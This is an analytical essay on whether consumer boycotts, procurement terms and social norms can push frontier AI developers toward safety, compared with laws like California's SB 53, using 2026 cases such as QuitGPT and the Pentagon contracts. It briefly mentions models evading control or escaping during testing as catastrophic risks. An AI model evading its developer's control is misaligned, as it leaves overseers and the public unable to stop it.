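# Consumer pressure, purchasing and social norms as ways to reduce AI risk, compared with rules on developers

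## Buyers, social norms and rules as ways to influence AI developers

People outside an AI company can use consumer pressure, purchasing conditions and social norms to influence how it develops its models. A subscriber may cancel over the company's conduct, or a hospital may insist on outside safety tests before it signs a contract. The main alternative is law, which imposes requirements on developers directly. Supporters of outside pressure hope it can make AI safer where legislation is slow or absent. Sceptics doubt that customers can recognise the dangers, or that they would pay to avoid them if they could.

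### Developers and dangers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a measure that is easier to apply than "most capable", so California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses computing power. It counts a model as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law puts the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are roughly five to eight such companies.

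The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some frontier models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. Counting the later stages of training does not solve the problem, because the figure already includes them, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. California's legislature partly anticipated this problem by requiring a yearly review of the definitions in SB 53. A definition based on capability is vaguer but will probably stay useful for longer.

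Three kinds of risk matter for an argument about buyers, and they differ in who gets hurt. Some harm falls on users, as when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. Misuse harms third parties, such as when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank or design a weapon. Loss of control means a model acts outside the control of both its developer and its user, and nobody can readily stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Its "malfunctions" include both unreliable answers and loss of control, which are very different for a buyer because the first harms the customer and the second may harm the whole world.

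SB 53 concerns only large-scale harms. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

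### Rules on suppliers and pressure from buyers

A supply-side rule places a legal duty on whoever develops or releases a model, regardless of who buys it. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. This reporting duty applies even to models the company has never sold.

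A demand-side lever puts pressure on a company by changing what buyers purchase or on what terms. In a boycott, people refuse to buy from a company in order to change its conduct; in a buycott, they buy from a company to reward its conduct. Some users seem to have done both around the beginning of March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on terms that its rival Anthropic had refused. Tillipman (2026) writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a user boycott helped push Anthropic's Claude to the top of the App Store.

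That episode also illustrates diversion, the share of lost business that goes to rival developers instead of leaving the market. A subscriber who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves money from one frontier developer to another. Total spending on frontier AI may not fall, so any gain in safety has to come from the difference between the two companies, or from what the company that lost customers does to win them back.

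Organisations can bargain with AI suppliers as well as leave them. They can set procurement conditions, which are requirements a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. Many organisations buy AI inside another company's product, as the American military has done by using Claude on classified networks through a system made by Palantir, a data-analysis company. These buyers often need their conditions to bind more than the company that signs the contract. They can use a flow-down, a contract duty that a supplier must pass on to its own suppliers. Tillipman warns that when a buyer gets AI through a middleman, the terms that matter may be in a separate agreement between the middleman and the developer.

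Buyers can also use private regulation, which means standards that companies, buyers, insurers or associations set and enforce without a statute. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) identify insurance, auditing, procurement and checks by investors as the promising forms. For example, even without an inspector, an insurer can give careless firms a reason to pay attention by charging them more. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone would protect society.

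All of these approaches depend on buyers, or somebody acting for them, being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. That is hard because safety is largely a credence good, one whose relevant quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. A customer who gets excellent answers for a year still has no evidence about how well the company guards its models against theft, or how closely it watches the AI agents that work on its own systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies.

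### What makes a rule a social norm

A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. This definition condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes. On her account, people prefer to conform only if they believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule (empirical expectations) and that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it (normative expectations). Sometimes they also believe that others may punish a breach, if only by shunning the offender. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person.

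Having outsiders test powerful models before release would be a social norm among AI companies if executives did it because they believed that the other companies do it and would hold a failure to test against them. An executive who would insist on testing even if no rival did it and nobody minded has a moral conviction. If the companies all test only because it saves them money on repairs, they share a habit.

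Bicchieri uses game theory to explain what such beliefs can do. Suppose two developers each choose between testing carefully and rushing. Without a norm, each does best by rushing while the other tests, second best if both test, third best if both rush, and worst if it alone tests. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both rush and get their third-best result. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A norm changes how the developers rank the outcomes. Each now ranks testing together first, rushing together second, rushing while the other tests third, and testing alone last, so each wants to do whatever the other does.

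So the norm makes careful testing stable, but rushing remains stable too. If a developer comes to believe that its rivals have stopped testing, it loses its own reason to test. In the encyclopedia's example, a large band of thieves moves into an honest community, and in time people stop expecting honesty and see no reason to practise it.

People also misjudge what others think. In an old study of landlords, all those interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were. If AI researchers similarly underestimate how many colleagues share their views, an open letter could change their behaviour without changing anyone's opinion, by showing them how many already agree. That would work only if the agreement already exists. Norms also can't be deliberately amended the way a legislature amends a statute.

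### Money, standing and compulsion

Discussions of "pressure" on AI companies tend to run together three mechanisms that work, and fail, under different conditions.

Buyers can influence a developer by reducing its revenue. For this to work, enough customers have to leave or demand new terms, managers have to connect the loss with the conduct at issue, and changing the conduct has to look cheaper than bearing the loss. A boycott may have little effect on a company with more demand than it can serve.

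Loss of standing puts pressure on a company through people whose respect the company or its staff want, whether or not those people are customers. An engineer may care more about a friend's contempt than about a drop in subscriptions. But standing depends on what the group admires, so a reckless release may raise a developer's reputation among people who value speed above all.

Courts and agencies can penalize developers that break the law, even if no customers have left. SB 53, for example, carries civil penalties. Legal penalties are possible only when the statute covers the conduct and the enforcer is willing to act.

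In real cases, the effects of consumer pressure and social norms are hard to separate. By 2 March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced new limits on domestic surveillance in the Pentagon agreement. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, which included the boycott, a threat to revenue, and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, which mainly threatened the company's reputation. Because the boycott and the letter came within days of each other, their timing does not show which of them influenced Altman, or whether either would have been enough alone.

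### Cases that strain the definitions

Governments are the hardest buyers to classify. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". This procurement condition pushed towards fewer restrictions, which shows that pressure from buyers does not inherently favour safety. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

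A useful test for telling a demand-side lever from legal compulsion is whether a private customer could have done the same. Any customer may take its business elsewhere. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), from a federal court in California, calls the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", while holding the broader measures against Anthropic illegal. No private customer can attach a statutory national-security label to a seller after a dispute. Nor could one use "government powers" to keep a seller's technology until it had a replacement, which the administration was ready to do if Anthropic withdrew Claude, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. Choosing another vendor is therefore a demand-side lever, and the label is legal compulsion, even though both reduce Anthropic's sales.

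The courts have not settled whether the compulsion was lawful. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

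Even ordinary government contracts can act like regulation. The Pentagon buys so much that its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Tillipman calls the practice "regulation by contract" and objects that a contract binds only those who sign it and lacks the public deliberation that goes into a statute. This objection is compatible with Axios' observation, because a large buyer can shape a whole industry through terms that outsiders have no right to enforce.

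Employees who refuse to work on a model withhold labour, an input to production, so an economist would class the refusal under supply. It is not a supply-side rule, though, because the employees have no legal duty to refuse. They are usually following a norm, in that they expect colleagues to refuse too, or to think less of them if they carry on. An engineer who would refuse alone, whatever anyone thought, acts from conscience. In either case, the company may lose money through delay and the cost of hiring replacements.

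A law can also bind users. For example, a legislature could forbid hospitals to use any model that outside experts had not tested. This would compel the hospitals and affect developers only through lost sales. A developer could decline the tests and sell to banks instead, which a rule on developers would not allow. But unlike a voluntary boycott, the law would bind every hospital, so a careless developer could not make up for losing the more careful hospitals by selling to less careful ones.

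### Why buyers may care too little

Buyers have good reason to avoid products that hurt them, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people who had not bought the product. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the term to AI risks whose consequences spread beyond those directly involved.

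*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI and may suffer a security breach. Let p be the probability of a breach, L the firm's own loss, and e the loss to outsiders as a multiple of L. The firm counts an expected cost of p × L, while society bears (1 + e) × p × L. If, to use invented figures, p is 1 per cent, L is $10 million and e is 4, the firm counts $100,000 and society bears $500,000. A deployment that earns $300,000 before those losses would then be profitable for the firm but leave society as a whole worse off. In the model, a firm that holds back for fear of its own losses can still deploy more than would be best for society.

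Making buyers more cautious does not close this gap. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which grows with the buyer's dislike of risk. But their formula counts only the buyer's own return, so it leaves out other people's losses unless someone deliberately adds them. Liability law can add them by making the responsible party pay. This works only where someone can trace the harm to an actor, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and that is difficult when AI agents act across many organisations.

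Buyers can even give developers an incentive to weaken safeguards against misuse, because a fraudster wants a model with weaker safeguards and pays like any other customer.

Loss of control complicates the argument, because the buyer might be among the victims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about competitors racing to build AI as capable as humans: they all face the same danger, whereas in a textbook externality a third party bears all the harm. Buyers and developers therefore have a selfish reason to be careful, but it is small compared with the total harm. If a disaster struck everyone on Earth equally, one customer would bear about one eight-billionth of the harm, and that customer's subscription would barely change the chance of the disaster.

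*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who assigned primary responsibility for most risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, rather than to buyers. Respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5 per cent for each of the 24 risks in the study, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The study describes these estimates as consistent with competition that discourages precaution, but they are equally consistent with the risks being hard to reduce.

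Some customers pay to protect strangers, out of conscience or because people they respect expect it. The sociologist James Coleman argued that norms emerge when an activity harms others and the person responsible faces no penalty. Disapproval then acts as a penalty that the market does not impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a norm's usefulness is usually not the reason it arose, so the need for a norm against reckless AI development does not guarantee that one will appear.

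## How lost customers could change a developer's decisions

Customers who cancel a subscription over safety usually hope that the developer will notice the missing money and change its conduct. That hope rests on six premises:

1. Buyers can tell safer developers from less safe ones.
2. Enough buyers act on the difference.
3. The money they withdraw is large beside the company's revenue and capital.
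4. The company connects the loss with a specific practice.
5. Changing the practice costs the company less than keeping it.
6. The change reduces the risk that worried the customers.

If any of these premises is false, customers give up a product and the risk stays roughly the same. But managers can act on a forecast, so the premises about numbers and money only need to seem likely to them. There is good evidence that customers can leave easily, but much weaker evidence that they would leave the right company or that any changes they won would apply to the most dangerous work.

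### The arithmetic of leaving

Suppose a developer has yearly revenue R and earns a share s of it from consumers. If a share b of that consumer spending leaves, the company loses

R × s × b.

Rivals pick up some of the money. With diversion d, the industry as a whole loses only

R × s × b × (1 − d).

A hypothetical developer with R = $40 billion, s = 0.5, b = 0.02 and d = 0.8 would lose $40 billion × 0.5 × 0.02, or $400 million a year. Rivals would collect $320 million of that, and the industry as a whole would lose the remaining $80 million.

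In these formulas b measures spending, which can differ a lot from the number of people who leave. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to *OpenAI*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. OpenAI has a little over 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界. So roughly nine in ten users pay nothing. When they quit, the company loses some advertising income and saves the cost of answering their questions. Losing one subscriber on a $200 plan removes as much subscription revenue as losing ten on the $20 plan.

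Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because serving customers takes expensive computing. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 33 per cent. At that margin, the hypothetical boycott would reduce profit by about $130 million if the company could get rid of the idle computers or use them for other customers. The loss would be larger if the company had already committed to paying for them.

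The company concedes when it expects to lose more by resisting than by conceding. Only customers whom a concession would keep or win back count towards the loss from resisting. If half of the $400 million is lost whatever the company does, conceding is worth at most $200 million a year in revenue. But a small boycott may be an early sign of a larger one, and a 10 per cent chance of losing $4 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $400 million.

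### Judging safety from outside

Safety is mostly a credence good, meaning that buyers can't be sure of its quality even after they buy it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. Customers such as hospitals and law firms can judge part of it, because they see the model's outputs, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make them responsible for evaluating whether those outputs suit their use. But they can't see the developer's security or training runs.

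A small extension of the arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Imagine two developers of equal size, one careful and one careless, each of which would lose $400 million if all its safety-minded customers left. These customers leave if they believe that their own developer is the careless one, and a fraction a of them judge correctly. The careless developer then loses a × $400 million and the careful one loses (1 − a) × $400 million. Leaving aside the customers each gains from the other, the reward for being careful is the difference:

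(2a − 1) × $400 million.

If three quarters of the customers judge correctly, being careful saves a company $200 million. If their judgments are no better than chance, each company loses $200 million whether or not it is careful. Consumer pressure can therefore cost developers money without giving them a reason to become safer.

Buyers who cannot inspect a company rely on its reputation, news of accidents, and outsiders' tests. Reputation and news can mislead them badly. A developer that publishes its own failures may look worse than one that keeps quiet, and a boycott of the company with the most bad press would lead companies to disclose less.

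There is little evidence on how heavily users weigh safety when they choose an assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025 and asked them to rate nine possible reasons for adopting each one, including price, answer quality, speed and recommendations from friends. Safety was not on the list, so the survey cannot show whether people care about it. The closest item, agreement with the assistant's content policy, was the strongest draw for users of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Awan and colleagues interpret this as the appeal of a less restrictive product. When they asked users of all the assistants about their frustrations, 22 per cent of the answers concerned made-up facts and 15 per cent concerned censorship, such as refusals to help with creative writing. Refusing to write a violent story is very different from safeguarding against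 biological weapons, but a company that tightens both at once will get complaints about the refusals.

### Who pays the developers

Consumers' leverage over a developer depends on how much of its revenue they supply, and at OpenAI that share fell during 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that consumers had supplied about 60 per cent of revenue at the start of the year and that businesses now supplied most of it, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that businesses supplied most of the revenue, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). 金融界 describes the split as about half and half.

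The invented developer therefore looks a lot like OpenAI. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $40 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The company told investors that the yearly rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September.

OpenAI's consumer revenue grew even as its share of total revenue fell. Sacra puts first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion, so the 60 per cent from consumers was about $3.4 billion. In the third quarter, consumers provided half of revenue, or $5 billion. Losing 2 per cent of consumer spending would therefore have cost OpenAI more dollars in the third quarter than in the first, but a smaller share of its total revenue.

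Anthropic depends on consumers much less than OpenAI does. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the filing that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, about 80 per cent of it from businesses that pay by usage. If consumers supplied all the rest, s would be 0.2, and losing 2 per cent of their spending would cut revenue by 0.4 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent at OpenAI.

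Such sums are tiny compared with the capital available to these companies. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to Dina, or about $400 million every three and a half days. Investors were willing to cover such losses, and OpenAI had recently completed an $11 billion first part of a new funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

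Anthropic raised $81.34 billion in its first public share sale, in November, about 200 times the loss in the invented boycott. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports the sale and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, which mostly reflects accounting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a first-half loss of about $80 billion to the company's rising share value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors held. It also reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in that half and $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

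There is a stronger case that a large and lasting loss of customers would change a developer's decisions. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including deals to lease chips. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. The smaller figure equals about seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company told prospective investors. A boycott that cost it 0.4 per cent of revenue for a few months would do little harm, but several years of slower growth would be a serious problem. Investors might also react long before the company ran short of cash.

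Consumers can impose a noticeable cost on a developer only if many more than 2 per cent of them leave, or if their leaving persuades business customers to follow.

### Why easy switching protects the industry

Leaving an AI assistant is easy, at least for keen users. Awan and colleagues compared assistants using a sample of 237 people. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, only 17.6 per cent used just one, and the average was nearly three. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek received almost identical satisfaction scores, so users would not expect to lose much by switching between them. Of the 14 who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 had come from ChatGPT.

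The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and through professional networks, and nearly 80 per cent of the respondents used AI daily. A retired teacher who has only used ChatGPT may find it harder to switch assistants than these respondents would. Habit seemed to matter even in this sample. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it later rated it 2.82. But some of the gap may exist because people who disliked their first assistant had already stopped using it.

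Awan and colleagues also asked paying users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Of the 69 who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5 per cent would keep their plan, 21.7 per cent would move to a cheaper one, 20.3 per cent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 per cent would stop using AI tools. So 58 per cent of those who would leave would go to a rival. If d is 58 per cent, the industry would lose about $170 million of the invented developer's $400 million, instead of $80 million. Among paying Claude users the figure is 80 per cent, but it is based on five people's answers.

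These are rough guides to d. People who leave because of a price rise may switch to a rival's free version, so the rival gains their use but not their money. Someone who already pays for two assistants and cancels one may also bring the rival nothing new. Diversion would be higher than the survey suggests among people angry at one company's conduct, since they have no reason to give up AI altogether, and zero among people who object to frontier AI as such.

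Good substitutes raise both b and d, which makes a threat to one company more credible but a threat to the whole industry less credible. Suppose the hypothetical developer had no serious rival. Few people would give up AI entirely, so perhaps only 0.5 per cent of consumer spending would leave (b = 0.005), and none of it would go to other developers (d = 0). The company and the industry would each lose $100 million. If good rivals appeared, raising b to 0.02 and d to 0.8, the company's loss would quadruple to $400 million, while the industry's would fall to $80 million.

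Leaving a developer works better for some demands than for others. If one developer refuses outside tests that its rivals accept, customers can move to a rival and come back when the policy changes. But when every frontier developer is racing to train more powerful models, customers have no better company to move to. Those who give up AI in protest would return only if the whole industry changed, so no single developer could win them back by slowing down.

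Customers who switch to a rival developer also help pay for its research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, or about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. Switching from OpenAI to Anthropic therefore reduces safety if its main effect is a closer race between developers.

Some AI developers are making it harder for customers to leave. According to Kahn, Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they commit to a fixed minimum spend under multi-year contracts they cannot cancel. A business that signs one loses much of its power to threaten to leave until the contract ends, so it should settle any safety conditions before signing.

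### Noticing the cause and counting the cost

A developer that loses customers still has to work out why, and revenue at these companies changes so much that a boycott could go unnoticed. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. The hypothetical boycott, spread evenly over a year, would reduce revenue by $100 million a quarter, about 3 per cent of that increase.

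A large change in revenue can have several explanations. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to about 47 per cent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz suggests that customers disliked several versions of its Opus model, that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and that Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. If some customers had also left over safety, the revenue figures alone would not have shown it. Customers who want a company to know why they are leaving need to say so when they cancel, preferably with a specific demand.

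Once the company knows the demand, its decision depends on how much meeting it would cost. Rewording a policy is cheap. The surveillance limits that OpenAI announced during the March 2026 boycott of ChatGPT were also relatively cheap, because they did not require it to delay a model. Holding back a new model could cost far more. If, in another invented case, a three-month delay cost OpenAI a fifth of a quarterly revenue increase like the latest one, it would lose $660 million in that quarter alone, more than the invented boycott would cost in a year.

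OpenAI has kept advertisements in ChatGPT despite its users' anger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the idea of advertising "unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI introduced the advertisements in February 2026 anyway, and many users were furious, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). By August the company said that advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many subscribers it lost over this. But withdrawing the advertisements would have been more profitable only if angry customers had cut their yearly spending by about $1 billion, less the cost of running the advertising business.

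Consumer pressure is least likely to succeed when it demands a change to a developer's central strategy. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that believes this would see stopping as a threat to its survival, and no plausible consumer boycott would threaten it nearly as much.

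The comparison of costs leaves out the possibility that the people in charge care about more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI. Its co-founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. They could accept an expensive safety measure that no customer had asked for or, if they thought the customers were wrong, resist a boycott that an ordinary board would have given in to.

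### Work that comes before the sale

Customers have most influence over the product they buy, so a developer could meet all their demands without reducing the main danger. A promise of better answers to medical questions can protect users, who will be able to see some of the improvement. Tighter checks on who may use a model can protect other people from misuse. Neither affects what happens while the company trains its next model or uses an unreleased one internally.

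Most of the computing money goes into developing models before customers can buy them. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and about four times as much on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. By the time a customer can refuse to buy a model, the developer has already trained it. If a thief has copied it or it has escaped its developer's control during testing, the refusal comes too late. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own researchers and never offer it for sale.

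Customers can stop buying from a company because of how it trained an earlier model. Managers who expect this have a reason to take care before they sell a model. The threat works only for conduct that outsiders eventually discover, so it depends on information that buyers mostly lack. It also gives managers no reason to avoid a disaster so large that later sales would no longer matter.

Customers could instead try to cut off funding for research, but the developers have plenty of other money. Before its share sale, Anthropic held $131 billion, enough to pay for research computing at the first-half rate for more than six years with no paying customers. Rising costs, salaries and its large computing commitments would use up the money much sooner, but it would still last long enough to train several more generations of models.

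## Consumer boycotts of AI companies

Boycotts sometimes win concessions, usually through bad publicity and with little effect on sales. The QuitGPT campaign of 2026, which urged people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT, roughly fits this pattern. OpenAI tightened a military contract within days of a surge in uninstalls, well before cancelled subscriptions could have cost it much money.

### How often companies give in

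*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), by Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, covers 133 American boycotts of listed companies between 1990 and 2005. About 25 per cent won a concession, according to *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from King's business school, Kellogg. King's assistants found the boycotts by searching five national newspapers, so the sample leaves out any that those papers ignored. Boycotts in general probably succeed less often.

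Some of the concessions were also easy for companies to make. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35 per cent more with minority businesses, but it did not have to change how it designed or built cars.

King estimated the cost of a boycott by comparing each company's share price with the price predicted from its past movements. Shares fell by about half a percent on average when activists announced a boycott, and by a further 0.7 per cent for each day of national press coverage. For a company worth $100 billion, half a percent is $500 million, which may worry a chief executive even if customers are still buying. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue", King said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017).

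Press coverage predicted a boycott's success better than the number of consumers who took part. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy coverage, especially if their reputation had already declined. Coverage may not have caused the concessions, because newspapers write more about serious grievances, which may also upset a company's staff, investors and the government.

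Companies can also respond to bad publicity by promoting themselves. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies significantly increased their public claims about good works and values. An AI developer could likewise announce a safety initiative without changing how it trains its models.

Later research gives less reason to expect consumer pressure to work. Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, used store visits and card payments to study more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. Campaigns started by consumers rarely succeeded, according to the Tippie College of Business article *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. Wang suggests that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power than consumers to change a company.

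### Brief losses and lasting ones

A boycott can raise sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells Latin American food, praised President Trump, and many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy Goya products. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) reports, from shopping records, that Goya's sales rose 22 per cent over two weeks, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Sales rose 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties and showed no comparable fall in heavily Democratic ones. Latinos, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

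Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes a study of purchase records from 33,486 households that had bought Goya products. Only 7 per cent of American households bought the brand regularly and so could boycott it, but anyone could join the "buycott" by starting to buy it. People following the news would have expected the boycott to have the larger effect, since more than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott.

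Bud Light, an American beer, lost sales for far longer. In April 2023 conservatives called for a boycott after the brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Purchase records from 150,000 households show that sales over the next three months were about 28 per cent lower than in the same months of earlier years. In the last quarter of 2023 they were 32 per cent lower. Sales volume was still down 30 per cent in February 2024, according to *The Bud Light "Brand Divorce" Part 4*, an analysis by the marketing standards board MASB. The brewer's North American revenue fell by $1.378 billion in 2023.

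Tesla's losses were larger still. Researchers at Yale compared monthly car registrations in more Democratic and more Republican counties as Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, became a partisan figure. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025) estimates that without Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 1 to 1.26 million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, an increase of 67 to 83 per cent. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that monthly sales would have been about 150 per cent higher by early 2025.

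The Yale estimate depends on separating the effect of Musk's politics from the effects of anything else that hurt Tesla more in Democratic counties. The researchers tried to exclude the effects of Tesla's ageing range of cars and growing competition, but some of the effect of competition might remain in the estimate if rivals arrived first in Democratic areas. The study also found that many buyers switched to other carmakers, whose sales of electric and hybrid vehicles rose by 17 to 22 per cent.

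Three differences probably explain why Bud Light and Tesla kept losing customers while Goya did not. Drinkers could replace Bud Light with a beer that tasted almost the same, whereas Goya's spice blends had no close equivalent. People also drink beer and drive cars in public, but few know which beans their neighbours buy. Finally, the losses continued after the initial anger because shops and bars gave Bud Light less space, which reduced sales even among people who had no objection to it, and Musk kept giving Tesla's critics new reasons to object.

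Like Bud Light, ChatGPT has good substitutes, but most people use it in private, and no shopkeeper can give it less shelf space. A rival's high place in an app store might have a similar effect to gaining shelf space, since it would put the rival in front of people who have never heard of the boycott. The closest precedent may be Spotify, which also sells subscriptions through an app. Kellogg Insight reports that Spotify's subscriber base kept growing through a boycott.

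Tesla's case also shows that a company can lose a large share of its sales without the person responsible changing course. Musk allied with Donald Trump and led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, while Tesla's lost sales were growing.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

QuitGPT began before the Pentagon contract, mainly in response to political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Trump. The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was also using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés, which gave the boycott a moral case beyond party politics, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. On an early version of its website, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and a technology industry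 fund that opposed state regulation of AI.

On 27 February, the government broke with Anthropic over limits on military use, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The campaign to boycott ChatGPT had already claimed 1.2 million participants a few days earlier, according to a comment on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post about the historian Rutger Bregman's support for the boycott.

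QuitGPT's count rose to 1.5 million, and then to 2.5 million about a week after OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract. Nearly half of the 2.5 million had joined before the announcement. The 1.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or signed up on the website (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*). The 2.5 million also included pledges to stop using ChatGPT (Fox 4, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, 2026), so neither figure measures how many people had stopped paying.

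Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, provides better evidence. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Uninstalls over the four days to 3 March averaged three times their level in the previous month. One-star reviews of the app in Apple's App Store rose 775 per cent on the Saturday.

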